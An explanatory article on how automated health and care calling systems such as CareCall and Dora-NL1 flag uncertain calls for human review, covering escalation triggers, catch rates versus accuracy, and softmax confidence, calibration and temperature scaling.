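# How automated calling systems use confidence scores, call length and rules to send uncertain calls to human reviewers

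## What it means for a calling system to flag its own uncertain calls

An automated calling system is software that telephones people, asks them questions in a synthetic voice and stores their answers. Hospitals use such systems to follow up patients after surgery. Health authorities have used them for active monitoring, in which they regularly contact people who may be infected and ask about symptoms. Most of these calls find no problem, which is the main reason to automate them. But the software sometimes misunderstands an answer, and no staff member is on the line to notice.

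Many automated calling systems escalate a conversation, or pass it to a person, when it meets conditions the designers have chosen, called triggers. *CareCall* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) describes a system of the same name that phoned people in COVID-19 quarantine and used three signals: the confidence of its language classifier (the top "softmax" value), the number of turns in the conversation, and a rule-based detector. Escalating fewer calls reduces the time staff spend reviewing people who are fine, but increases the risk of missing calls that needed a person.

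### How a spoken answer becomes a record

An automated system might call a man in quarantine and ask whether he has a fever. If he answers "no", a speech recogniser turns the sound into text, and a language classifier turns the text into one of a few fixed answers, here "no fever". A dialogue manager stores that answer and chooses the next question, perhaps whether he has a cough, which a speech synthesiser reads aloud. The system's turn and the man's reply make one exchange. When the call ends, the stored answers form its record, and the clinic sees only this record unless somebody opens the transcript or the recording.

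Each stage works mainly from the output of the stage before, so an early mistake carries into later stages. Mistakes can also be very common. Walker, Langkilde-Geary and colleagues (2002), in *Automatically Training a Problematic Dialogue Predictor for a Spoken Dialogue System*, studied 4,692 calls to How May I Help You, an AT&T system that handled customers' requests over the phone and had the same stages. It interpreted the caller correctly in 36.1% of exchanges and picked the wrong task in 20.2%. In another 43.1%, the recogniser received no speech to process because the caller was silent or spoke when it was not listening. Speech recognition has improved greatly since then, but timing is still a problem. Adams, Acosta and Rajpurkar (2025), in *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine*, describe the methods for detecting when a patient has finished speaking as fragile.

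Errors in the recogniser matter most when they fall on small words. Engineers usually grade recognisers by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) point out in *WER is Unaware* that turning "there is some extra bleeding" into "there isn't some extra bleeding" barely changes this rate. They had two clinicians rate 298 mistranscribed patient utterances, some from real follow-up calls and some from mock consultations, and found that word error rate was a poor guide to how clinically serious the errors were. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found something similar in an experiment reported in *Beyond WER*. They added background noise to recordings of 272 simulated consultations and left the rest of the pipeline, a language model that writes a structured note, unchanged. Mild office, café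 and traffic noise raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points, but roughly doubled the share of unsafe notes, which was 13.6% with clean audio. In one example, the recogniser missed the word "don't", and the note listed a rash that the patient had denied.

The classifier can fail even when the transcript is perfect. When CareCall asked one person about fever, they replied, "Yeah. Nothing like that." A human listener understands this as a no, but a yes-or-no classifier has evidence for both answers.

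The dialogue manager adds a different kind of error because it acts on what it receives. *Findings from Experiments of On-line Joint Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a system that discussed images with its users. In some of its failed dialogues, the software detected a "goodbye" that nobody had said and ended the conversation. In another case, an AT&T caller wanted to know the size of a bill, but the company's system took this for a request to charge a call to another number. It asked for the number, got one and completed the call, so the log looked like a success.

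Repeating a question does not always recover an answer that the system failed to capture. Wanten, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation*, tested Dora-NL1, a Dutch system that phones patients after cataract surgery. When its confidence in a reply falls below a preset threshold, it asks the patient to repeat or rephrase, up to twice. One week after surgery, six patients in the study had new floaters, specks that drift across the field of vision. The system failed to capture two of those reports and repeated the question. Both patients then said no, which left a clear but wrong answer in the record.

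### Live transfer and after-call review

*SCOPE* (2026) defines escalation for the purpose of checking customer-service chats. A reply escalates if it transfers the user to a live person, opens a ticket for a human specialist, or tells the user that a person will be in touch. Giving out a phone number or asking a clarifying question does not count. Excluding clarifying questions matters because a model may ask one when it should escalate. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on synthetic healthcare episodes and found that one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, asked for clarification in 70% of the cases that called for escalation and escalated 10% of them.

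Escalation can happen at two points. In a live transfer, a person takes over while the caller is still on the line. In after-call review, a person reads the log and may phone back.

A system has to decide whether to transfer a live call on very little evidence. In the AT&T data, 97% of calls lasted five exchanges or fewer. Walker and colleagues trained a program to predict which calls would go wrong, meaning that the caller hung up, a supervising agent stepped in, or the system carried out the wrong task. About a third of calls went wrong, so a program that always predicted success would have been right 67.1% of the time. The trained program was right only 70.1% of the time after one exchange, 78.1% after two, and 87.0% with the whole call. A variant that also estimated whether the system had understood each reply found 31.6% of the failing calls after one exchange and 49.5% after two, so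 it still missed about half of them at the point where a transfer would have been most useful.

After-call review can use the whole call, including how it ended. It suits calls where a delay of a few hours does no harm. The English version of Dora works this way in Britain's National Health Service. *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* describes a fixed algorithm that turns patients' answers into a summary and a "Pass" or "Fail" recommendation, which a clinician then reviews.

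The drawback of reviewing a call after it ends is that the patient may not pick up again. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* describes a trial of a mental-health chatbot in which staff followed up alerts about possible suicide risk by phone and text message. Only 25 of 81 people responded in one phase and 73 of 172 in the other. People in quarantine are easier to reach because they have a duty to answer, and CareCall failed to connect on 7.3% of its calls.

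Healthcare in Europe's *Integrating technology into care* reports that a programme of automated blood-pressure calls escalated urgent cases immediately and the rest within 24 hours.

### Serious answers and doubtful ones

The blood-pressure calls went to a nurse or medical assistant when a reading fell outside the patient's range or when the patient mentioned a symptom such as chest pain. The system escalated these calls because it had detected something serious. A system can also escalate a call because its interpretation of the conversation is uncertain, whatever that interpretation is. Adams and colleagues argue that medical voice agents should do both, and CareCall did.

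These two reasons for flagging a call cover different failures. A trigger that checks only for serious answers is affected by every earlier error in processing the call. If the system mistakenly records "no floaters", that trigger has nothing serious to find. Only a trigger based on doubt could flag the call, and only if the misunderstanding left some trace, such as a low confidence score or a repeated question.

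Some misunderstandings leave hardly any signs for a system to detect. After two exchanges, the AT&T predictor classed 68.5% of the wrong-task calls as successful, compared with 35.6% of the calls in which the customer hung up. Walker and colleagues suspected that this was partly due to a shortage of training examples, so they trained and tested a second predictor on equal numbers of successful and wrong-task calls. It classed only 21.3% of the wrong-task calls as successful, but it also flagged 38.9% of the successful calls, compared with 5.9% for the original predictor.

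The reason for a flag also matters to whoever receives the call, because a reported symptom needs a medical decision, while a garbled answer may only need a person to ask the question again. Dora-NL1 labels a call "potential clinical concerns" when the patient reports a worrying symptom, but it also defaults to that label when information about a symptom is incomplete or the patient asks something it cannot answer. This is cautious, but Wanten and colleagues think it may have added to the number of unnecessary flags.

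### Four outcomes, and why accuracy misleads

Because no clinician is present during each call, safety depends on whether the system picks out the right calls to escalate. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* makes this point about patient-facing AI in general. There are four possible outcomes, since a call either needed a person or did not, and the system either escalated it or did not. The numbers below come from the Dutch cataract study, in which 87 patients received both an automated call and an ordinary telephone consultation one week after surgery. The clinicians who held the consultations did not know what the system had concluded, and their decision determines whether a patient is counted as having needed a person.

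| | Needed a person | Did not need a person |
|---|---|---|
| **Escalated** | Caught: 1 | False flag: 50 |
| **Not escalated** | Missed: 0 | Rightly left alone: 36 |

The table gives two measures. The catch rate, known in medical papers as sensitivity, is the share of calls needing a person that the system escalates (caught calls divided by caught plus missed calls). Here it is 1 out of 1, or 100%, but a single patient is too few to establish much, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 20.7% to 100%. The escalation volume is the number or share of all calls that go to people, including both caught calls and false flags. Here it is 51 of 87, or 59%.

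Accuracy, the share of all calls the system sorts correctly, is a poor substitute for either. Dora-NL1 sorted 37 of the 87 calls correctly, or about 43%. A system that never escalated a call would have sorted 86 correctly, or about 99%, but would have missed the one patient who needed attention.

Accuracy can mislead when few calls need a person. Suppose that 100 calls in 10,000 do. A system that never escalates is 99% accurate but has a catch rate of zero. Another system catches 90 of the 100 and raises 500 false flags. It is only 94.9% accurate and gives staff 590 calls to review, but most health services would surely prefer it.

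High accuracy on easy cases can also hide missed escalations. The weakest model that Zheng and colleagues tested chose an acceptable action in 91% of episodes with complete and consistent information. Across the full test, which also included conflicting, outdated and late-arriving facts, it missed 97% of the required escalations. Their best model scored 97% on the clean episodes but still missed 32% of the required escalations across the full test. These results show that the two measures can differ widely, but they are weak evidence about any deployed service because the episodes were synthetic, the models were small, and a single author set the correct answers.

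Missed cases and false flags also have different consequences. For AT&T, Walker and colleagues weighed the expense of having a human agent take a call needlessly against the revenue lost when a badly served customer leaves. In a medical service, a missed case may harm a patient's health.

How accurate the system's flags appear depends on who decides that a call "needed a person". A clinician who listened to recordings of 100 of the week-one Dora-NL1 calls found potential concerns in 44 of them, whereas the ordinary consultations found a concern in only one patient out of 87. The system wrongly flagged 12 of the 56 calls in which the clinician found no concern, and 50 of the 86 in which the consultations found none. Three weeks later, hospital examinations found four patients whom the system had passed but who needed a change of treatment. Three of them had no symptoms, only inflammation visible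 under a slit lamp (the microscope used for eye examinations), which a telephone call probably could not have detected.

### Two meanings of "false positive"

A "false positive" can mean that the symptom classifier recorded a symptom the person does not have, or that the escalation trigger escalated a call that did not need a person (a false flag). Dora-NL1 wrongly recorded individual symptoms in 2.6% to 6.6% of the patients without them, judged against the clinician who reviewed the recordings. It wrongly escalated 58% of the calls that needed no one, judged against the ordinary consultations. The rates differ partly because the reference standards differ, and partly because a call covers five symptoms and one doubtful answer about any of them is enough to flag the whole call. Wanten and colleagues report a "false positive rate" of 57.5%, which is 50 out of all 87 calls. The 58% above follows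 the usual definition and divides by the 86 calls that needed no one.

At one point, the CareCall paper calls for few "false positives" where the context makes clear that it means missed symptoms. Its published error counts cover the classifier's decisions on each turn, not how well the escalation triggers worked. The classifier's one false negative was a person who reported symptoms that the system did not confirm, but the case still reached a human monitor, so the system as a whole did not miss it.

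## CareCall: a COVID-19 calling system that used all three signals

CareCall began in March 2020 as a project of NAVER, the company behind South Korea's best-known search engine, and Seongnam, a city on the edge of Seoul. Public health centres were phoning people one by one to ask about symptoms, and the list was becoming too long for their staff to handle. NAVER received a request to build an automated system within three days. According to the company's report on its AI services (NAVER, 2022), CareCall grew out of AiCall, a product that answered phone enquiries and took bookings for small businesses.

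### Two questions, twice a day

CareCall phoned each person twice a day and asked yes-or-no questions about fever and respiratory symptoms. Each topic had its own classifier, which chose between "symptom" and "no symptom". If nobody picked up, the system redialled twice at ten-minute intervals and then emailed the official in charge.

People often answer a yes-or-no question with something other than yes or no. In NAVER's example, someone who is asked whether it is a good time to talk might say "that's fine", "could you call later?" or "who did you say you were?". The developers compiled likely replies to each question and a separate set of speech in regional dialects.

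Lee and colleagues, who described the system in 2020, include one conversation with a cooperative person and one with a talkative person. A cooperative person's reply contains little besides the answer, which makes it easier to classify and keeps the call short. A talkative person adds other remarks, which can contain evidence for the wrong answer or something important that neither classifier detects, such as having run out of medicine.

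### Which logs went to public servants

Humans reviewed CareCall's calls only after the calls had ended. The system sent a call's log to a public servant when a classifier recognised a symptom, or when the three signals suggested that the system might have misunderstood. If a symptom was recognised, the public servant could then contact the person.

The top softmax value of a two-way classifier ranges from 50%, when both answers look equally likely, to 100%. The ambiguous reply "Yeah. Nothing like that" should give a low value. The number of turns describes the whole conversation, and tends to rise when the system has to repeat itself or the person keeps raising other subjects. A rule-based detector checks explicit conditions, such as a keyword or a count of failed questions, so it can flag a call even when the classifier gives a wrong answer a high softmax value.

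These signals suit a team with little time because a classifier already produces softmax values, turns are easy to count, and engineers can write rules before they have recorded any calls.

### Results from March to June 2020

Lee and colleagues report on 13,904 calls and 27,808 turns. That is exactly two turns per call, so a "turn" here is probably one classified reply to one of the two questions, not everything that either side said.

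The classifiers recorded 257 symptoms that people did not have. Each of these false positives would have sent a log to a public servant, so nearly all of them were probably false flags. They averaged about two a day over the whole period, which is a light burden.

The false-positive rate was 1.95% of turns in March and 0.72% from April to June. Since the overall rate was 0.92%, about 4,600 of the turns must have been in March, with about 90 false positives, and about 23,200 in the later months, with about 167. With that many turns, a drop this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

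Even the lower rate creates a fair amount of work when cases surge. In November 2020, as infections spread around Seoul, CareCall made more than 3,000 calls in one day for a municipality in Gyeonggi Province. At a rate of 0.72% of turns, that many calls would produce about 43 false positives, on top of any logs that staff had to read because the system had low confidence.

People hung up on 14.6% of calls. If that percentage refers to the same 13,904 calls, about 2,000 ended early, several times the number with a false positive. Someone who hangs up before the second question gives the classifier no answer to mislabel, so the error rates do not include this kind of failure.

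### Retraining on the calls that staff corrected

When public servants found a wrong answer in a log, their correction became training data for the next version of the classifier. This is an efficient way to collect examples because staff are reading the logs anyway, and those logs include many of the replies that are hard for the software to classify. Lee and colleagues credit the fall in false positives partly to this feedback and partly to updates to the model, but they do not separate the two effects. False positives may also have fallen because people who received two calls a day for two weeks learned what sort of answer the software could handle.

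Retraining on reviewed calls is weakened by the fact that staff do not see all errors equally often. They see every false positive, because a recognised symptom always triggers escalation, but they see a false negative only if something else about the call raises a flag. Suppose the classifier misclassifies 100 replies, recording 90 healthy people as ill and 10 ill people as healthy, and the doubt signals flag 4 of those 10. Staff then correct 94 replies, and 90 of those corrections train the classifier to predict "no symptom" more readily.

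Over several rounds, this could reduce false positives but increase the number of missed symptoms, while the published error rates would appear to improve. Symptoms that staff confirm can also go into the training data, which partly offsets this bias. Adding randomly chosen calls that raised no flag would offset it further. There is no sign that CareCall's classifiers drifted this way, but a falling false-positive rate does not rule it out.

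NAVER states that the developers focused on minimising false negatives so that the system would not miss anyone with symptoms, but whether they succeeded depends on a much smaller number than 257.

### One missed symptom in 27,808 turns

Lee and colleagues count one false negative in 27,808 turns, or 0.36 per 10,000. A rate based on one event is imprecise, because by chance there might have been none or four. A standard way to account for this is to find the highest true rate that would still give a 5% chance of seeing at most one error. If errors occur independently and the expected number is λ, that chance is e^(−λ) × (1 + λ), which falls to 5% when λ is about 4.74. Dividing 4.74 by 27,808 gives about 1.7 per 10,000, so the true rate could be nearly five times the observed one.

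That would still be a low rate, but it is a share of all turns, including all those in which a healthy person said no. A classifier cannot miss a symptom that nobody reports. The more useful figure is the share of reported symptoms that the classifier recognised, and calculating it requires the number of turns in which people reported one. Lee and colleagues do not give that number, and the answer changes a great deal with it:

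| Turns in which someone reported a symptom | Share recognised, with one miss | Lowest true share compatible with one miss (one-sided 95% bound) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 61% |
| 100 | 99% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.5% |

The catch rate of the whole system is unknown for the same reason. It could be higher than the classifier's, since a call the classifier misreads can still reach a person through the doubt signals, as happened with the one known miss.

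Some errors may also have gone unnoticed. An error in an unflagged call would come to light only if staff checked such calls too, perhaps by auditing a sample, or if the person later turned out to be ill. NAVER deleted each person's data after two weeks, when the duty to report symptoms ended. This protected people's privacy but left little time to review past calls.

### Missing numbers on the triggers

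Lee and colleagues publish almost no data on the three signals, although these are the most distinctive part of CareCall's design. They give no threshold values, so the cutoff for escalating a call could have been a top softmax value of 60% or 99%. They also give no formula for combining the signals, so we don't know whether one doubtful signal was enough to escalate a call or several had to agree.

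They also do not count the logs that went to staff because of uncertainty. If 1% of the calls had been flagged as uncertain, public servants would have had about 139 extra logs to read, and at 10% they would have had about 1,390. Without this count, nobody can work out how many calls were escalated or how much staff time the system saved.

Finally, they did not compare the full system with versions that lacked one of the signals, so the results don't show whether the turn count, for example, caught any calls that the softmax value had missed. CareCall is a real example of using all three signals, but it provides no evidence that three work better than one.

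### Similar calls in South Gyeongsang and Sydney

Other health authorities ran automated COVID-19 calls, and their published figures leave out different information. SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, built NUGU Care Call for people in quarantine or under active monitoring in South Gyeongsang Province. Joesulgina reports in *SK Telecom AI Service Responding to COVID-19* that in its first month in 2020 the system made 24,000 calls to 2,442 people and spent 258 hours on the phone, or just under 40 seconds a call. SK Telecom and the province said the system cut the related work at health centres by about 85% and detected 40% of new confirmed cases.

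The 40% is hard to interpret as a detection rate. If there were only five new cases that month, it would mean two people. The other 60% may not have been on the call list, or may have had no symptoms to report when CareCall called them.

A system in Sydney shows more clearly how much work doubtful answers can create. *Curious thing, an artificial intelligence (AI)-based conversational agent for COVID-19 patient management* (Chow, 2023) describes automated calls to people who had already tested positive and were isolating at home with a low to moderate risk of serious illness. The calls went out at 11:00 each day, with a second attempt at noon, and by 12:30 nurses had a colour-coded spreadsheet of the results. They had to act on urgent answers within the hour. They then dealt with "priority" calls, people who had not picked up, transcripts for review and, last, people who had hung up before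 answering any questions.

Between September and December 2021, the system held 32,001 conversations with 6,323 patients. At first, 61.7% of calls needed no follow-up, and this rose to 71.1% after the team improved the script and the procedures around it. The rest still needed a follow-up, although only 4.24% of calls in the study were urgent.

Some of the extra work came from answers that the software could not classify and so flagged for the clinical team. Chow notes that flagging only a clear "yes" would have meant fewer calls for senior nurses. It would also have removed a safeguard for any patient whose "yes" the software failed to recognise. Chow does not report how many deteriorating patients the automated calls missed, so we cannot judge whether reducing the nurses' calls would have justified the risk.

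### CareCall after the quarantine calls

The COVID-19 calls ended in March 2022, when South Korea began asking people to contact a health centre themselves if their symptoms changed. By then, according to NAVER, CareCall had made about 1.3 million calls for 18 municipalities. The error counts from 2020 cover about 1% of that total. Assuming two turns a call, CareCall would have missed about 90 symptoms over the two years at the observed false-negative rate, or about 440 at the upper bound of 1.7 per 10,000. These figures are rough illustrations, because the classifiers and the callers both changed.

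NAVER had already begun using the name CareCall for a different service. *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Deploying Conversational AI* (Jo, Epstein and colleagues, 2023) studies a version of that service that phones people who live alone, usually once or twice a week, and chats with them for two or three minutes. A large language model, HyperCLOVA, generates its side of the conversation. After each call, classifiers mark meals, sleep, general health, going out and exercise as positive, negative or unknown. They also raise an emergency alert for signs such as chest pain or difficulty breathing. In Seoul, where 301 people received the calls, the city hired 14 part-time workers to monitor the recordings and alerts and to phone anyone who seemed unwell.

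Free conversation makes some of the older signals harder to use. In a quarantine call, extra turns could mean that something had gone wrong, but a lonely person who talks for longer may be enjoying the call. The software may also never ask about a given subject. When local officials wanted questions about medication or dementia, the developers replied that they could make such questions more likely but could not guarantee them. An "unknown" status might therefore mean that the person answered unclearly or that the topic never came up. NAVER seems to have worked on this since, as current NAVER Cloud documentation describes a mode that adds conversations with a set purpose to the free chat.

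Many of the people who received the calls wanted CareCall to detect emergencies and summon help automatically. The developers decided against this because they did not trust the detection enough. One told Jo and colleagues that the team did not want to promise detection in a contract and then miss even a single case. Users may expect more than the developers were willing to promise. NAVER cites a survey of older people in Busan's Haeundae district in which 95% of respondents thought CareCall would help if a safety problem arose.

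An unanswered call matters more when the person lives alone. By October 2022 the software highlighted anyone who had not answered for two weeks. *Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure* (Jo, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) also describes officials contacting people who had missed a certain number of calls in a row. In the study's call logs, 66 people whose version of CareCall remembered earlier conversations disclosed more detail about their health than 81 people whose version did not, which gives the classifiers and the officials more information.

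The service has grown quickly. Asia Economy's *Naver's 'AI Check-in Calls' for Elderly Living Alone* reports that it had 30,000 users in 128 South Korean cities, counties and districts by August 2024. In one of them, Suncheon, a welfare officer noticed signs of illness in what a person said during a call, visited, and found that the person had cirrhosis and needed emergency care. The Japanese city of Izumo adopted the service the following year, according to NAVER's *CLOVA CareCall Adopted in Izumo, Japan* (2025). Asia Economy's *Naver Cloud Showcases 'Naver Care Call' at Japan's Largest Public Sector Exhibition* (2026) reports that the service was presented to Japanese local governments in May 2026. That November, 유 (2026) reported in *네이버, 의료 AI 이어 시니어 케어까지···헬스케어 사업판 키운다* that the company had given CareCall its own terms of service while expanding further into care for older people.

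The most ambitious study of the newer service's benefits, conducted by Yonsei University and published by NAVER (2026), compares regions that adopted CareCall with regions that did not. It gives a figure of 44.2% for solitary deaths among people aged 60 and over. The executive summary describes this as a reduction in such deaths, but the main text describes it as a smaller increase than in the other regions. The main text's claim is weaker because deaths could have risen in both groups of regions.

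The study also estimates CareCall's value at about 14.4 billion won, based on a survey of the institutions that run it. Time saved on phone calls accounts for only about 15 million won of this, and the largest share comes from preventing suicides and solitary deaths. The researchers calculated that share by multiplying the number of risks that institutions said they had detected by the social cost of a death, and they credited CareCall with the full amount. Any false flag among those risks would therefore count as a death prevented.

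## Softmax confidence: how it is computed and which errors it finds

CareCall's classifiers gave each possible answer a score before choosing one. Such scores, known as logits, can be any positive or negative number and are hard to interpret on their own. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = e^(zₖ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

Here zₖ is the score of answer k, n is the number of possible answers, and e is about 2.718. The softmax confidence is the largest of these probabilities, and it belongs to the answer the system records.

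Suppose CareCall asks a man about fever, and his reply gets a score of 2.0 for "no symptom" and 0.5 for "symptom". Since e^2.0 is about 7.39 and e^0.5 is about 1.65, the probability of "no symptom" is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or 0.82, which leaves 0.18 for "symptom". The system records "no symptom" with a softmax confidence of 0.82. If the threshold were 0.90, this reply would be a reason to escalate the call.

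When there are only two answers, the confidence depends only on the gap between their scores. If the gap is d, the confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). A gap of 1.5 gives 0.82, a gap of 3 gives 0.95 and a gap of 5 gives 0.99, so even a moderate gap can look like near-certainty.

Softmax also divides all of the probability among the answers on the list, even when none of them fits. If the man says only that his groceries have not arrived, the probabilities of "symptom" and "no symptom" must still add up to 1, and one of them may be high. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) gave random noise to a network trained to read handwritten digits, and its average confidence in the digit it picked was 91%.

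Engineers can also use the same probabilities to measure doubt by margin or entropy. The margin is the difference between the top two probabilities, here 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread, and is the sum of −p × log₂(p) over all the answers. It is 0 when one answer has all the probability and highest when every answer is equally likely. For the man's reply it is 0.69, where the maximum for two answers is 1.

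With two possible answers, softmax confidence, margin and entropy all rank replies in the same order from most to least doubtful, so a system like CareCall gains nothing by switching between them. With three or more answers, the rankings can differ. Suppose a question allows "yes", "no" and "not sure", and one reply gets probabilities of 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02 while another gets 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The softmax confidence is 0.50 for both. The first reply has the smaller margin (0.02 against 0.25), which makes it look more doubtful, but the second has the higher entropy (1.50 bits against 1.12), which makes it look more doubtful by that measure. The difference may be small in practice, since Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a measure similar to entropy and its results closely followed those of softmax confidence.

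### Ranking right and wrong answers

A threshold on confidence finds errors only if wrong answers tend to get lower values than right ones. Researchers call this property ranking and usually measure it with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than random guessing, while 100% means that a single threshold could separate every error from every correct answer. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) uses AUROC in this way to compare image classifiers.

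Hendrycks and Gimpel made the top softmax value the standard starting point for finding a classifier's errors. In one of their tests, a classifier judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, which resembles CareCall's task because there were only two possible answers. It got 11.9% of 25,000 test reviews wrong. Its confidence in those wrong answers averaged 74%, which would badly mislead anyone who read it as the chance of being right. Wrong answers still usually received lower confidence than right ones (AUROC 82%). They found that the top softmax value also helped to some degree with images, news stories and speech recognition.

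An AUROC of 82% means that if you pick one correct and one wrong answer at random, the wrong one will have the higher confidence nearly one time in five. Any confidence threshold that flags the wrong answer in such a pair also flags the correct one, which adds to the calls that people must review.

Suppose a classifier is right about 95% of replies and ranks them perfectly, giving every wrong answer a lower confidence score than every right one. Staff could then take the least confident 5%, and no errors would remain in the rest. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) use this ideal as a benchmark in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* and study why real classifiers fall short of it. Poor ranking is only one cause. Some replies are ambiguous. If a woman says she feels "a bit warm, maybe", even an attentive nurse would have to ask again. The classifier may also be too simple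 for its task, or the replies it receives may differ from those it was trained on.

### Calibration and overconfidence

Confidence scores can rank answers well by how likely they are to be right and still overstate or understate that likelihood. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 of every 100 answers with 80% confidence are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) showed that the neural networks of the time were often overconfident.

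Guo and colleagues used expected calibration error to measure how far a network's confidence differs from its accuracy. To calculate it, you sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. If a classifier gets 80 of 100 replies right at a confidence of 0.9 and 60 of 100 right at 0.6, the gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the expected calibration error is 0.05, or 5%. Most of the networks they tested had calibration errors between 4% and 10%. On one set of images, a modern 110-layer network had a calibration error of 16.5%, while a much smaller network of an older design was less accurate but had a calibration error of only 4.9%.

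Poor calibration comes partly from training, which adjusts a network to give correct answers higher probabilities. Once the network gets nearly all its training examples right, it can still improve its training score by pushing those probabilities closer to 1. In one training run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while calibration got worse.

Good calibration does not guarantee good ranking, or the reverse. A classifier that is right 95% of the time and gives every reply a confidence of 0.95 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help identify the replies it got wrong. A classifier that gives 0.99 to every reply it gets right and 0.98 to every reply it gets wrong is far too confident about its errors, yet a threshold of 0.985 would catch them all.

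Calibration error can also look low just because the task is easy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, note that if a model gives every answer the same confidence, its expected calibration error is the gap between that confidence and the model's accuracy. When they compared pairs of language models, the more accurate model tended to get the better calibration score, but this advantage often shrank or reversed once they controlled for accuracy.

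CareCall's classifiers made known errors in only about 0.9% of turns. A version that gave every answer a confidence of 100% would therefore have had an expected calibration error of about 0.9%, but a confidence threshold would not have flagged any calls for active monitoring.

### What temperature scaling repairs

Guo and colleagues compared several ways of correcting overconfidence. Temperature scaling, a simple method, worked best on images and about as well as the others on text. It divides all the scores by the same positive number, the temperature T, before applying softmax. With a temperature of 2, the man's scores of 2.0 and 0.5 become 1.0 and 0.25, and his confidence falls from 0.82 to 0.68. The recorded answer stays the same because dividing by a positive number doesn't change which score is largest.

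Engineers choose the temperature that gives the correct answers the highest overall probability on labelled examples kept out of training. This cut the expected calibration error from 6.6% to 1.8% on film-review sentences with two possible labels, and from 8.0% to 4.1% on posts from online newsgroups. The error rose very slightly on Reuters news stories, where it was already below 1%.

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the idea to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether a two-answer classifier's probabilities varied too much or too little.

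Temperature scaling does not help a two-answer classifier find more errors. After scaling, the confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)), where d is the gap between the two answers' scores and T is the temperature. The temperature is the same for every reply, so replies with larger gaps still have higher confidence. With a temperature of 2, a threshold of 0.90 on the original scale selects the same replies as a threshold of 0.75 on the new one.

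If staff kept the threshold at 0.90 after scaling, more calls would go to review and reviewers would catch more errors. Raising the original threshold to 0.988 would have exactly the same result. Scaling makes it easier to choose a threshold because, if the calibration is good, replies with a confidence of 0.75 are wrong about a quarter of the time. It doesn't change the trade-off between review work and missed errors.

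When there are three or more possible answers, temperature scaling can slightly change how replies rank by confidence. Suppose one reply has scores of 2, 0 and 0, and another has 1.2, 0 and −10. Their confidences are 0.79 and 0.77. A temperature of 2 changes them to 0.58 and 0.64, so the first reply now has the lower confidence. Rabanser and Papernot note that such reordering can bring small improvements. In their tests on images, though, temperature scaling improved calibration but barely changed how well the classifier separated right answers from wrong ones. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks helped most, because it changed the ranking.

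Other experiments also show that calibration and the ranking of errors can change separately. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), which concerns models that label each pixel of an image, temperature scaling raised one model's calibration error from 0.035 to 0.043, while its AUROC for finding errors stayed at 0.722. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) reports on histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with one of a few fixed values. One version gave the best calibration of all the methods tested but usually made the ranking worse. With only about ten possible values, many replies get the same confidence, so a threshold cannot separate the doubtful ones from the safer ones.

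Temperature scaling can also fail when a service makes very few errors. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the calibration examples include no errors, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which pushes every confidence to 100%. At CareCall's known error rate of about 0.9%, a random sample of 100 replies would have roughly a 39% chance of containing no errors. A simple safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1, so that scaling can lower confidence but never raise it.

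### Confident errors and unfamiliar callers

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier makes some confident errors. If it assigns 99% confidence to 10,000 replies, about 100 of them will be wrong, and a review threshold of 90% will catch none of those errors. Raising the threshold above 99% would catch them, but staff would then have to review all 10,000 replies.

Softmax confidence is less reliable when new callers differ from the people whose replies engineers used to train and calibrate the system. Temperature scaling relies on the two groups being similar. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites earlier research in which both accuracy and calibration worsened as the data changed, and Rabanser and Papernot found that such changes also made classifiers confidently wrong more often.

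A softmax threshold set using one source of data can let through many more errors on data from another. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) describes software that looks for disease in photographs of the back of the eye. Its developers set the threshold so that accepted answers would be 95% accurate. On new photographs from the original source, the software accepted 88% of cases, and 94.7% of those answers were correct. On two other collections, it accepted 67% and 59% of cases, and accuracy on the accepted cases fell to 85.0% and 66.5%.

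The share of cases below the confidence threshold rose from 12% to 33% in one collection of unfamiliar photographs and 41% in the other. Users would have had about three times as much to review, yet they would still have received far more wrong answers than they would have expected from the threshold. Something similar might happen to a phone service that expanded to a region with a different dialect, although speech and photographs may not change in comparable ways.

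Ten years after Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper, the top softmax value is still the usual baseline. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) explains one reason it misses errors. An image classifier summarises a picture as a list of numbers, converts the list to scores, and reduces the scores to a single confidence. In one common network the list has 768 numbers, so it can change slightly in 768 independent directions, and in 767 of them the confidence stays almost the same. An odd picture can therefore differ from everything in the training set and still receive a high confidence.

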